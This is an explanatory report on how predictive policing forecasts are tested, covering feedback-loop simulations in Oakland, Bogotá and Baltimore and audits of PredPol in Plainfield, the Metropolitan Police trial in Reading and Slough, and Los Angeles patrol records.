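Hospital data can reveal violence that nobody reported to the police. If hospitals treat 100 stabbing victims from one district and police have records of 60 of the attacks, police have recorded about 60% of the stabbings there that led to hospital treatment. If the figure in another district is 90%, a map of recorded stabbings understates stabbings in the first district relative to the second. These rates probably don't apply to all knife crime, because people are unlikely to report minor wounds and threats as often as serious stabbings.

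In the year to March 2026, hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object in England and Wales fell by 5%, to 3,337, and recorded knife crime fell by 8%, to 48,774, according to the ONS. The fall in admissions makes it less likely that recorded knife crime fell only because fewer offences were reported, but these national figures don't show whether reporting differs between neighbourhoods.

There is only one hospital admission a year for about every 440 hexagons on the Home Office's map, so analysts would have to combine several years of data or use much larger areas. They also need to know where each attack happened, because the patient's home address is not a safe substitute. Hospitals can supply that location only if staff ask the patient and write down the answer.

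If the locations are good enough, an analyst can score a forecast twice, once against police records and once against hospital records. Homicides can serve the same purpose because police learn of nearly all of them. Wheeler used them in London to test a ranking based on assaults. Outside records have gaps too, since some wounded people avoid hospital. But if one model scores better on police records and another on hospital records, the force should find out how reporting differs between the two sets of marked cells before choosing either model.

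## Simulations of forecasts trained on unequal records

Surveys and hospital records pick up only some of the crimes that police miss, so nobody can score a forecast for a real city against all the crime in it. In a simulation, the researcher decides where every crime happens and which crimes police record, and can compare the forecast with all crimes and with recorded crimes. But the results depend on assumptions about crime, reporting and patrols that may not hold in any real city.

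### Two districts over five months

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South. Each has 100 drug possession offences a month, and nobody reports any of them. Six police patrols have always worked in North and four in South. Each patrol finds 4% of the offences in its district, so in the first month police record 24 offences in North and 16 in South.

Each month, the forecast marks the district with more recorded offences, and the force moves one more patrol there. In the second month, seven patrols in North record 28 offences and three in South record 12. The forecast marks North again, and by the fifth month all ten patrols are there.

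| Month | Patrols in North and South | Recorded hit rate | True hit rate | Recorded hit rate if offences move | True hit rate if offences move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 70% | 50% | 66% | 45% |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 80% | 50% | 73% | 40% |
| 4 | 9 and 1 | 90% | 50% | 83% | 35% |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 30% |

The recorded hit rate climbs to 100%, although North never has more than half of the offences. The last two columns show what happens if people start avoiding the patrols, so that ten more offences move from North to South each month. The forecast then gets worse every month while its recorded hit rate rises. By the fifth month, 140 of the 200 offences happen in South and police record none of them.

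This loop occurs only with offences that police discover themselves. If the offences were burglaries, and householders reported 40% of them regardless of where police patrolled, police would record 40 in each district every month and have no reason to favour North.

The outcome also depends on the rule for moving patrols. If the force split its patrols in proportion to the previous month's records, it would keep six in North and four in South indefinitely. The imbalance would not grow, but the force could never tell from its records that the split was a mistake.

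### The urn model

Splitting patrols in proportion to recorded crime is safe only if the districts have the same amount of crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues prove this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn of balls, a standard device in probability theory. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in district A and black balls for those in district B.

Every morning, the force draws a ball at random from an urn, sends its only officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's crime rate. If he finds one, the force adds another ball of the same colour, which makes that district slightly more likely to be chosen the next day. If he finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

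Suppose the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls and the crime rates are equal. The red share will average 60% over many runs, however long they last. In a single run, it drifts for a while and then settles, usually between 50% and 70%. Where it settles depends mostly on luck in the early days. The old records therefore have a permanent effect on where patrols go.

If the crime rates differ, the urn behaves much worse. Let p be the current share of red balls, and let a and b be the crime rates in A and B. The expected share of red among new balls is

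p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Ensign and colleagues use an example in which the rates are 11% in A and 10% in the other district. When p is 50%, the formula gives 52.4%, which is A's share of the crime. But the extra red balls raise p, so the officer visits A more often and the share rises again. When p is 90%, 90.8% of new balls are red. The share of red among new balls is always higher than p, so the urn drifts towards 100% red, and nearly every visit eventually goes to A, which has only slightly more crime than the other district.

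This can take an extremely long time. Without random variation, an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour would need to hold more than a trillion balls before 90% were red, if the crime rates were 11% and 10%. With rates of 20% and 10%, it would need only 4,500, which a busy force could record in a year or two. The urn changes slowly because it never discards a ball, so each new record matters less than the last. If the force instead split its patrols by the previous month's records alone, A's share would rise from half to 90% in about two years, even with rates of 11% and 10%. Small differences in crime are therefore mainly a danger in systems that discard old records quickly.

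Ensign and colleagues also model crimes reported by residents, and conclude that these reports weaken the runaway feedback but cannot remove it. Suppose district A has 110 offences a month and district B has 100, and the whole patrol force would find 40% of a district's offences if it were all sent there. If residents also report 40% of offences in both districts, and no offence is recorded twice, A ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, close to its 52.4% share of the offences. If residents report only 4%, A ends up with 63% of the patrols, and if they report nothing, it gets all of them. The feedback should therefore be weak for burglary, which residents often report, and strong for drug possession, which they rarely report.

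Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. The force keeps each one with a probability equal to the other district's share of the visits, so it keeps a smaller share of the records from the district that officers visit more. In the third month of the two-district example, eight patrols recorded 32 offences in North and two patrols recorded eight in South. Keeping 20% of North's records and 80% of South's leaves 6.4 on average in each, which correctly shows that the districts have equal crime. The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a force could use it without access to the vendor's code.

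The correction would not work in the fifth month, because South then has no patrols and no records. It also assumes that officers find crime at the same rate as it occurs. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in North as in South, North will still appear to have twice as much crime after the correction.

### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a forecasting algorithm on real police records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could use a health survey to estimate drug use independently of police records. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the census, to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-by-150-metre cell.

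By this estimate, drug users lived all over Oakland, roughly in proportion to the population. But police drug records from 2010 clustered around West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents had low incomes and were not White.

The algorithm was the self-exciting model that PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors, had published in a journal. Lum and Isaac trained it on the police records and counted how many days in 2011 it would have marked each cell. The marked cells closely followed the police records and missed most of the wider spread in the survey estimate. Isaac (2018) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Human in the Loop*, that the forecasts would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the White rate, and at other groups at about 1.5 times the White rate.

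That result involves no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added no records. In another run, Lum and Isaac gave marked cells a 20% chance of extra discovered crime each day. The model's forecasts then placed more and more of the crime in the cells it had already marked. The 20% was an assumption, so the run shows the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in Oakland.

The comparison with the health survey also depends on the assumption that drug users commit drug offences where they live. The two researchers did this work at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit whose *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) states the assumption openly. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends it on the grounds that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession.

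This is reasonable for drug use but less so for drug possession in public, which is easier for police to find. Some streets may have more people carrying or selling drugs than their number of resident users suggests. Where people carry drugs could therefore explain part of the gap between the two maps, but probably not all of it. HRDAG points out that the feedback result does not depend on the survey map.

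PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* (2016) that police can enforce drug laws selectively, so the company used reports of offences such as robbery and car theft. Oakland was not a PredPol customer, and the study used none of the company's predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes.

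The objection is partly fair, because a simulation with drug records cannot show that forecasts of car theft are biased. But MacDonald's reason for excluding drug crime is the same problem that Lum and Isaac demonstrated. The company also may not always have excluded it. Isaac cites emails to the San Francisco police from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes the company predicted.

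HRDAG also argues that the general point largely holds whatever the offence, because neighbourhoods may differ in how much crime residents report. Testing this requires a simulation that uses only victim reports.

### Victim reports in Bogotá

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) built such a simulation from the 2014 Bogotá survey, which had found large differences in reporting between districts. In the simulation, police discovered no crimes themselves, and patrols affected neither crime nor reporting, so no feedback loop could form.

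The researchers generated six years of crime with a self-exciting process, then deleted crimes at random until each district had the number that the survey implied. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crimes. To simulate police records, they deleted more of these at random according to each district's reporting rate. They trained one self-exciting model on the true crimes and another on the recorded ones, using about four years of data. Each model marked the 50 riskiest cells in a grid of one-kilometre squares on each of 189 days. The researchers repeated the whole simulation 50 times, generating new crimes each time.

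The model trained on complete data marked about the right number of cells in every district. The model trained only on recorded crime marked, on average, 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it marked 126.1% of the correct number, or 3.3 cells too many on an average day. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed an average of at least 0.73 true crimes a day before the model marked it, 2.7 times the 0.27 needed in Kennedy.

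The errors did not follow social class. Wealthy Usaquén had too few marked cells, while the districts with too many were middle or working class. Akpinar and colleagues warn that the pattern could differ in other cities.

These results depend on the assumption that every cell in a district has the same reporting rate. The researchers also assumed that crimes happened in the victims' home districts. The forecasting model closely matched the process that generated the simulated crimes, so real forecasts would have other errors on top of those from unequal reporting.

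The researchers tried to correct for unequal reporting by dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of marked cells, but these were often not the cells with the most crime.

### Why errors grow as cells shrink

The remedy helps less than expected because a district's reporting rate is an average, and the rate in a single cell can differ greatly from it by chance. Suppose victims report 40% of burglaries everywhere. In a district with 2,000 burglaries, the share reported to the police will almost certainly be between 38% and 42%. In a cell with ten burglaries, police could easily record anything from one to seven, and dividing by 40% would give estimates from 2.5 to 17.5.

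Ranking the cells then becomes unreliable. If one cell has ten burglaries and another has seven, there is a 20% chance that police record more in the second and a 17% chance that they record the same number in both. If two neighbourhoods have 1,000 and 700 burglaries, the chance that police record more in the second is practically zero.

Real differences in reporting can also cancel out over larger areas. Suppose residents of one housing estate report 20% of burglaries and residents of the estate next door report 60%. If both estates have the same number of burglaries, a map cell that covers both has a reporting rate of 40%, which might match the rest of the city. A map with a separate cell for each estate shows three times as many burglaries in the second.

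Large areas therefore give more accurate estimates of relative risk, but a patrol cannot watch a whole neighbourhood. Combining several years of records reduces random error, but not the difference between the two estates.

### Three methods in Baltimore

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared three ways of directing patrols in Baltimore. One used a version of PredPol's model. The other two represented ordinary hot-spot policing and used kernel density maps, one with a month of records and the other with at least a year's.

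The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019. On the first day, each method had all the earlier police records. From then on, it received only the crimes that simulated officers detected and, in half of the scenarios, a random 40% of all crimes as reports from the public. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two together had a 75% chance, and three had an 87.5% chance. The researchers ran eight scenarios, combining 40 or 400 officers, public reports or none, and all crime types or only aggravated assault. They averaged 20 runs of each.

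Accuracy here means the share of crimes that officers detected. PredPol's model had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average share of officers in five scenarios, and the smallest gap in officers relative to crime in six.

But its lead shrank over time. On the last day, the long-memory kernel map was the most accurate in six of the eight scenarios. Officers became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with PredPol's model, in six with the one-month kernel map and in three with the long-memory map. This fits the urn calculation, in which a system that uses more old records changes more slowly.

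The direction of the racial bias depended on the type of crime. With only aggravated assault, PredPol's model increasingly assigned officers to Black neighbourhoods. With all crime types, it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. Lum and Isaac's result for drug crime in Oakland therefore does not apply to every city and offence.

Semsar and colleagues found that methods that spread officers more evenly were also more accurate, but their detection rule makes this likely. The rule gives each officer a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, one officer in each will detect ten in total on average, while two officers in the same neighbourhood will detect 7.5. A 50% chance is also very high for a single officer covering a whole neighbourhood, particularly for burglary. A lower chance would give the methods fewer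 detected crimes and could change how fast the feedback loop develops.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation treats Baltimore's police records as all the crime that happened, which the researchers acknowledge is untrue. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but one has half the reporting rate, a method that sends half as many officers there therefore looks perfectly fair. The simulated public also reported 40% of crime in every neighbourhood, so the study cannot show the effects of unequal reporting.

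It does not fully isolate the feedback loop either. Crime in the real records changes with the seasons, and none of the scenarios gave the methods every crime each day. A run with complete records would have shown how much the patrols would have shifted without the feedback loop.

### Whether the data or the model is to blame

Akpinar and colleagues attribute the errors in Bogotá to the data. They repeated their test with a moving average of past crimes in each cell, a much simpler method than the self-exciting model, and the results were similar. HRDAG takes the same view of Oakland and says any reasonable model would have produced very similar predictions from those records.

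In a 2022 study that Semsar and colleagues describe, Adriane Chapman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that PredPol's model caused the bias. Chapman's team ran the model on three sets of crimes: one spread at random, one mostly random with two hot spots, and real data from Kent in England. Patrols went to the ten top-ranked areas each day, and after 48 days all three sets had clearer hot spots than before. When the researchers removed the feedback from the random set, no hot spots formed.

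Semsar and colleagues object that removing the feedback changed the data but not the model. They add that hot spots might appear simply because there were only enough police for ten areas. Different methods gave different results with the same Baltimore records, so they conclude that the data and the model both matter.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Akpinar and colleagues had no patrols in their simulation, so the only bias they could find was in the records. Chapman and colleagues simulated random crimes with no initial bias, so any bias that appeared had to come from the feedback loop. In the two-district example, the old patrol pattern causes the initial 60% to 40% split in the records. Whether that split stays the same or grows to 100% to 0% depends on the rule for moving patrols, which is not strictly part of the data or the forecasting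 model. A police force that wants to avoid the problem should examine that rule as well as the software.

In a 2017 study that Semsar and colleagues also summarise, Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher affiliated with PredPol, tested how much bias it takes to change a model's estimated settings. He altered real crime data by between 2% and 20%, as if officers had misclassified offences, and counted a change in the settings as noticeable if it exceeded one standard deviation. Adding 10% more crimes was enough to cause a noticeable change, whereas he had to remove a larger share of crimes to have the same effect. This is of little use for judging the effect on patrols, because the size of a change in the settings does not reliably show whether different cells will make the list.

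### From a simulated city to a real one

A simulation can show that a feedback loop is possible under given conditions, but not that a particular city has one. Whether it does depends on quantities that none of these studies measured, such as how many extra offences one more patrol discovers, how reporting varies from cell to cell, and whether officers patrol the forecast areas. The simulations used 20%, 50% or no discovered crime, and the results varied with the share used.

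None of the simulations included crime prevention by patrols, either, and prevention could reverse the loop. Suppose a cell has 20 burglaries a month and residents report ten of them. Patrols arrive and prevent half the burglaries, so police record only five. Another cell with eight recorded burglaries moves ahead of it on the list, the patrols leave, and burglary in the first cell goes back up. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a forecast could lead police to withdraw patrols from a place because the patrols had reduced crime there.

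A force can test how exposed it is to the ordinary feedback loop if its records show whether an officer or a member of the public discovered each offence. It can train the model with and without the police-discovered offences and compare the cells that each version marks for patrol. If the two lists are nearly the same, police-discovered offences have little influence on where patrols go. Unequal reporting by victims would affect both lists, so this check cannot detect it.

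## Audits of systems that police bought

An audit compares the forecasts that a working system issued with the crimes that police later recorded. Unlike a back-test, it covers the product a police force bought, with the settings the force chose, and nobody can tune the model afterwards. Audits are rare because vendors seldom release their forecasts. The most detailed one covers Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people that subscribed to PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021). Lum and Isaac had earlier applied PredPol's algorithm to Oakland's drug records.

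### 23,631 predictions in Plainfield

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published the Plainfield audit in 2023. It had found the software's predictions on an unsecured company server, and the city's police supplied crime reports and a log of officers' visits. From 25 February to 18 December 2018, the software issued 80 predictions a day, 23,760 in all. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a box about 500 by 500 feet and one of the police department's four overlapping shifts, each 11 hours and 15 minutes long.

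A prediction counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the right type inside the box during the shift. The boxes in the company's reports varied in size and were often off-centre, so The Markup used boxes 600 feet square. These were 44% larger in area than 500-foot boxes, which favoured the software.

Because a patrol can prevent a predicted crime and make the forecast look wrong, The Markup removed the 129 predictions for boxes that police had visited, which left 23,631. Including them made no significant difference to the results. Police recorded no matching crime in the 44 robbery and assault boxes that officers visited, but this is not evidence of deterrence, because 44 predictions would produce an average of only a quarter of a match at the success rate of the unvisited boxes.

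These are the results for the two largest categories:

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes recorded | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes matched by a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 20 robberies and assaults matched 32 predictions, because some predictions overlapped in place and time. Across all the crime types it forecast, the software matched 34 of 336 recorded crimes, or 10%.

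Some of the crime reports gave only an intersection or a block as the address, and police counted only the most serious offence in each incident. The Markup checked or located hundreds of addresses by hand after finding that Google's automatic service sometimes placed them thousands of feet from their true locations.

A bigger uncertainty is whether officers ignored the software. Plainfield officials told The Markup that they had never used it to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. But Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. If officers made visits that the log missed, they may have prevented some crimes, which would make the software look less accurate than it was.

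### Testing the comparison with darts

The Markup concluded that the software did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". It did not give a success rate for randomly chosen locations, but one is easy to estimate.

Union County (2019), the county that contains Plainfield, puts the city's land area at 6.02 square miles, and Census Reporter's *Plainfield, NJ* gives 6. That is enough for 466 boxes of 600 by 600 feet. The audit covered 297 days, or 594 periods of 12 hours. If the 139 robberies and assaults had been spread evenly over the city and the clock, the chance of one in a given box during a given 12-hour shift would have been

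139 / (466 × 594) = 0.05%

The software's rate of 0.6% is about 11 times this base rate. For burglary, eight of 10,141 predictions matched, or 0.08%, which is about twice the base rate of 0.04%.

Counting each crime only once gives a lower figure for robbery and assault. The software matched 20 of the 139 crimes, about seven times as many as the three or so that random boxes would have matched, and that difference is far too large to be luck. For burglary, the software matched eight crimes, and random boxes would have matched about four. Luck would produce eight or more matches about 7% of the time, so the audit leaves some doubt about whether the burglary forecasts had any skill.

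These ratios depend on the assumption that crime is spread evenly across place and time. If a quarter of Plainfield is parkland and other places where nobody gets robbed, the elevenfold advantage falls to about eightfold. If the software made its robbery predictions mostly for shifts with twice the average number of robberies, about half of the advantage would come from the timing of robberies, which police already know. Using the exact shift length instead of 12 hours raises the ratio slightly, to about 12.

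So "slightly better than darts" is roughly fair for burglary but wrong for robbery and assault. Random guessing is a very weak baseline, however. Someone who knew only which 9% of the city had all the robberies and assaults, and guessed at random within that area, would also have been right 11 times as often as someone guessing across the whole city.

The most important test of the software is whether it beats a simple map of past crime, and nobody has published that test for Plainfield. There are signs that such a map would have done well. When The Markup ignored the type of crime, 18% of the predictions coincided with a crime report, compared with about 1.1% for random boxes. The software was therefore marking places where police record a lot of crime of every kind, and a count of past reports would find many of the same places. The Markup has published its data and code, so anyone could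 run a rough version of the test by counting the crimes from March to July, marking the same number of boxes as the software did, and scoring both methods from August to December.

### Why the success rate had to be low

The software made 5,722 predictions of robbery or assault, and police recorded 139 such crimes. If each crime could match only one prediction, at most 139 / 5,722 = 2.4% of the predictions could have been correct, however good the software was. The limit for burglary was 1.1%. Overlapping predictions raise these limits somewhat, but only to a few per cent.

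The number of predictions was therefore a large part of the problem. Plainfield got 80 a day, while police recorded about one crime a day of the types predicted. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, the median among the company's other customers in its data was 107 predictions a day. Niles, Illinois, which has about half as many people as Plainfield, averaged 231.

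A forecast with a low success rate can still be clearly better than chance, as the robbery and assault forecasts in Plainfield were, but that does not make it useful to patrols. An officer would have had to watch a Plainfield box for an average of 179 full shifts for each match, and visits to the boxes lasted only about 20 minutes. At that length, an officer would have been present during a predicted robbery or assault about once in 6,000 visits. Ferguson told The Markup that the long time windows were a flaw, because the software was meant to get officers to the right place at the right time.

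The company sold the software on the promise that visible patrols deter crime, so catching robbers in the act was never the main purpose. Field trials can test whether patrols have that effect, but they can only deter crime where it would otherwise occur, and few of the boxes would have had any. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. A police captain told The Markup that the money might have been better spent on the department's summer mentoring programme.

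### Four forecasts in Reading and Slough

London's Metropolitan Police tried three commercial products and a model by its own analysts. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) describes the accuracy test. It took place in Reading and Slough, two towns west of London, because most London boroughs were already using the forecasts. Before every eight-hour shift from 12 January to 5 April 2015, each provider forecast where burglary, robbery, theft from the person and theft from vehicles would occur. For each crime type, a provider could mark up to 0.3125 square kilometres per town, or 0.8% of Reading and 1% of Slough.

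The table shows the results alongside Plainfield's. For Plainfield, coverage is the share of the city's area and hours that the predictions took up, and the PAI (hit rate divided by coverage) counts each crime once.

| | Crimes recorded | Coverage | Hit rate | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainfield, robbery and assault | 139 | 2.1% | 14% | 7 |
| Plainfield, burglary | 116 | 3.7% | 7% | 2 |
| Reading, four crime types | 293 | 0.8% | 9–18% | 11–23 |
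| Slough, four crime types | 455 | 1% | 4–10% | 5–10 |

The Plainfield robbery and assault forecasts, which The Markup compared to darts, have a PAI within the range for Slough. Bryant and colleagues described the English results as within the range that other studies had found. The two audits sound so different mainly because The Markup reported the share of predictions that were right, while the English audit reported the share of crimes caught. By The Markup's measure, the English forecasts would have looked bad too. Each product marked at least five boxes per shift for each crime type, or about 5,000 boxes in Reading over the 12 weeks, and the best of them caught about 52 crimes, a success rate of around 1% at most.

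Low success rates may explain why many officers distrusted the forecasts. An officer who visits boxes with a 1% success rate will nearly always find nothing, even if the PAI is 20. In a Metropolitan Police survey with about 100 responses, 56% judged the forecasts inaccurate or no more accurate than earlier methods. In separate interviews, officers often complained that the boxes covered places they already knew about or places where nothing happened.

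Most of the success in Reading came from predicting theft from the person in the town centre. Hit rates for this crime ranged from 13% to 54%, compared with 0% to 5% for burglary. A large share of the correct predictions that the evaluators examined were in the town centre, around a shopping centre with 90 shops, where anyone who works in Reading could have guessed that such thefts happen.

The in-house model could have served as the simple baseline that Plainfield lacked. It scored each square in a 250-metre grid by the crimes in and around it over the previous three weeks. A crime from the past week counted three times as much as one from the third week back, and closer crimes counted for more. But the companies took part on condition that nobody identify their products. The published report labels the four forecasts A, B, C and D, so readers cannot tell whether any commercial product beat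 the free in-house model.

In Reading, hit rates differed significantly only between the best product and the worst. So whichever letter the in-house model had, its hit rate there was not significantly different from those of at least two of the three commercial products. With only 293 crimes, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but a force would want better evidence than this to justify a subscription.

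Short shifts also made the scoring less certain, since only 45% of burglaries and 36% of thefts from vehicles could be placed within a single shift. Bryant and colleagues first used the midpoint of the period in which each crime could have happened. They then tried an aoristic method, which divides each crime among the shifts in proportion to how much of that period falls in each. A burglary between 10.30 p.m. and 8.30 a.m. counts as 0.05 of a crime in the late shift, 0.8 in the night shift and 0.15 in the early shift. The aoristic method raised the hit rates slightly in most cases. In Plainfield, the same uncertainty may have reduced the number of burglary matches credited to the software.

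Location errors could matter more. The evaluators cite West Midlands research which found that police had recorded the correct location for only 31% of robberies, with an average error of 193 metres. Some boxes in the trial were only about 150 metres wide. The evaluators did not check Thames Valley Police's records, but if they were that inaccurate, many crimes would be wrongly counted as hits or misses.

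### Which neighbourhoods the software marked

Before the Plainfield audit, The Markup and the news site Gizmodo used the same leaked predictions to study which neighbourhoods the software marked. Their 2021 analysis covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police forces and sheriff's offices. They counted the predictions in each census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. They then compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions with the jurisdiction as a whole.

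In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the block groups marked most often had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. Black residents were overrepresented in 25 jurisdictions and Latino residents in 21. If the 32 includes every jurisdiction where either group was overrepresented, chance alone could produce about 28. The figures for White residents are stronger evidence of a racial disparity, because White residents were overrepresented in only about eight jurisdictions and chance would produce about 19. Low-income households were overrepresented in 27.

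Across all block groups, the relationship was weaker. The analysts calculated the rank correlation between predictions and population in each jurisdiction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for households earning under $45,000. Block groups are much larger than the prediction boxes, so block-group figures can hide differences between blocks. In 36 of 46 mostly White block groups whose population had changed little, the predictions fell most often on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents. Census data can also overstate how many predictions fell on a group. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes were on shopping-centre car parks, but the analysis assigned them to the well-off White residents nearby.

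None of this shows whether the forecasts were accurate, and that was the journalist Jesse Singal's main criticism in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022). He pointed out that an accurate forecast would also mark more boxes in poor and Black neighbourhoods if more crime happens there. The Markup had suggested that differences in reporting would affect the predictions, since Black victims report violent crime more often than White victims. Singal replied that this gap is small compared with the gap in victimisation.

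His figures support him on that point. From 2006 to 2010, 54% of Black victims of violence in the national survey said the police knew about it, compared with 46% of White victims. In 2008, Black people were about 2.2 times as likely as White people to be victims of completed violent crime. Combining these figures would make the rate of violence known to police about 2.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. Equal reporting would reduce that to 2.2, so most of the difference would remain. But these are national averages for violence, so they cannot show whether the software placed the right number of boxes in a particular neighbourhood or whether its burglary forecasts were any good.

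An accurate forecast can still concentrate patrols on one group of residents far more than the crime figures would suggest. Suppose every cell in one neighbourhood has six burglaries a year and every cell in another has five, and police can patrol only as many cells as the first neighbourhood contains. The forecast with the highest expected hit rate selects every cell in the first neighbourhood and none in the second, though cells in the second have nearly as many burglaries.

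PredPol's founders examined this conflict in a 2018 study of Indianapolis. According to The Markup, they found that Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. An adjusted algorithm spread patrols more evenly but was less accurate. The company kept the original, and MacDonald, its chief executive, told The Markup that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The force and the public have to decide whether a more even spread is worth a lower hit rate, which they can't determine from an accuracy score.

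An auditor could test for excessive marking by dividing each neighbourhood's predictions by the crimes that victims later reported there. The auditor would need to leave out offences that police discovered themselves. If neighbourhoods with similar numbers of reported crimes got very different numbers of predictions, the software or its settings would need explaining. MacDonald said the company advised against forecasting drug crime, but The Markup found that four of the 38 agencies had forecast it, including Piscataway, New Jersey, with nearly 9,600 predictions.

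The way police set up the software can inflate the number of predictions. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted assaults at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days. The company said this was partly because the police had set up too many shifts and so received repeated predictions. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence, though arrests are a poor measure of how many assaults happened.

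### Patrol records in Los Angeles

The Markup did not test accuracy in 2021 because it lacked records of which boxes officers had visited. Los Angeles had such records, but they were unreliable. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, compared two systems that logged the time officers spent in PredPol boxes. In one, officers entered a code when they arrived and another when they left. The other used the location of their cars. For the Devonshire area, the code system recorded 3,877 hours in 2018 and the car system recorded 901. For Harbor, the code system recorded nine hours and the car system recorded 373.

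The car data for January 2019 showed 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police building. Five visits were recorded as lasting more than ten hours, but according to their logs, the officers were generally elsewhere, answering calls.

In its audit of Plainfield, The Markup was able to remove every box that police had visited because there were only 129. In Los Angeles, where the software made about 1,000 predictions a day, removing every box that a police car drove through could discard much of the data, especially for boxes on busy roads and near police stations. But if an auditor kept those boxes, they couldn't distinguish wrong forecasts from crimes that patrols prevented. They would have to decide how long a visit must last to count, and report the results for several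 cut-offs.

The inspector general did not measure the accuracy of the forecasts. The office noted that recorded patrol time in the boxes rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018, while vehicle crime, the only kind the city used PredPol for, fell by 3%. It declined to attribute the fall to the patrols because of problems with the records and the many other factors that affect crime. It recommended that the department reconcile the two systems, keep police buildings out of the boxes and look for independent evaluations.

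### Getting the data

To test accuracy, an outside auditor needs every forecast as the vendor issued it, including the exact box, shift and crime type. The crime records should show when and where each offence happened, when police recorded it, and whether a victim or an officer discovered it. The auditor also needs a log of patrol visits, and several earlier years of crime records to build a baseline. The audit is impossible without the forecasts. It can still be done without a baseline, but the result is harder to interpret.

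Police and vendors have rarely supplied all of this. For the 2021 analysis, The Markup sent more than 100 public records requests to 43 agencies. Eleven agencies supplied arrest data, eight supplied stop records and five supplied use-of-force records. Only Plainfield and Portage, Michigan, provided everything The Markup asked for, and Portage's patrol log covered just two days. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it used the software.

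The company did not provide its past predictions. MacDonald instead offered The Markup free use of the software on public crime data, which would have allowed a back-test but not a check of what customers had received. The journalists declined. In the English trial, the vendors supplied forecasts, but only on condition of anonymity. The Los Angeles inspector general had direct access to the police department's systems but could not reconcile the patrol records.

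Many American agencies refused to provide patrol logs, saying they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access the data. A police force can avoid this problem with a contract that requires the vendor to deliver a copy of every forecast and patrol log in a format the force can keep and publish. It is too late to do this with Geolitica, which planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which took over Geolitica's customers, said it had not bought the prediction code, so those customers cannot use the Plainfield results to judge the accuracy of their new software.

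## Field trials and the effect of patrols on the score

Once police act on a forecast, their patrols can change the records that an auditor later uses to score it. In the invented city of 400 cells, the 20 marked cells had 40 of the month's 200 crimes, a hit rate of 20%. Suppose all 200 crimes were burglaries, and patrols would have prevented a quarter of those in the marked cells. Police would have recorded 30 burglaries in the marked cells and 190 in the city, and the hit rate would have dropped to 16%, although the forecast was no worse.

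Patrols that search for drugs can raise a forecast's score. Suppose a forecaster picks 20 cells at random, and police would normally record 100 drug offences a month in the city, five of them in those cells. If officers search people there and find 15 more offences, the marked cells have 20 of the 115 recorded. The hit rate rises from 5% to 17% and the PAI from 1 to 3.5, although the forecast has no skill. The extra records can also start a feedback loop.

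### Scoring only the unvisited cells

The simplest remedy is to leave out every cell that officers visited, as The Markup did in Plainfield. This works if officers made few visits or chose the cells for reasons unrelated to crime, but their choices are usually related to crime. Suppose ten of the 20 marked cells would have three burglaries each and the other ten would have one each. Officers who know the district visit the first ten. The remaining ten have 10 of the 170 burglaries in the unvisited part of the city, which gives a PAI of 2.3 instead of 4.

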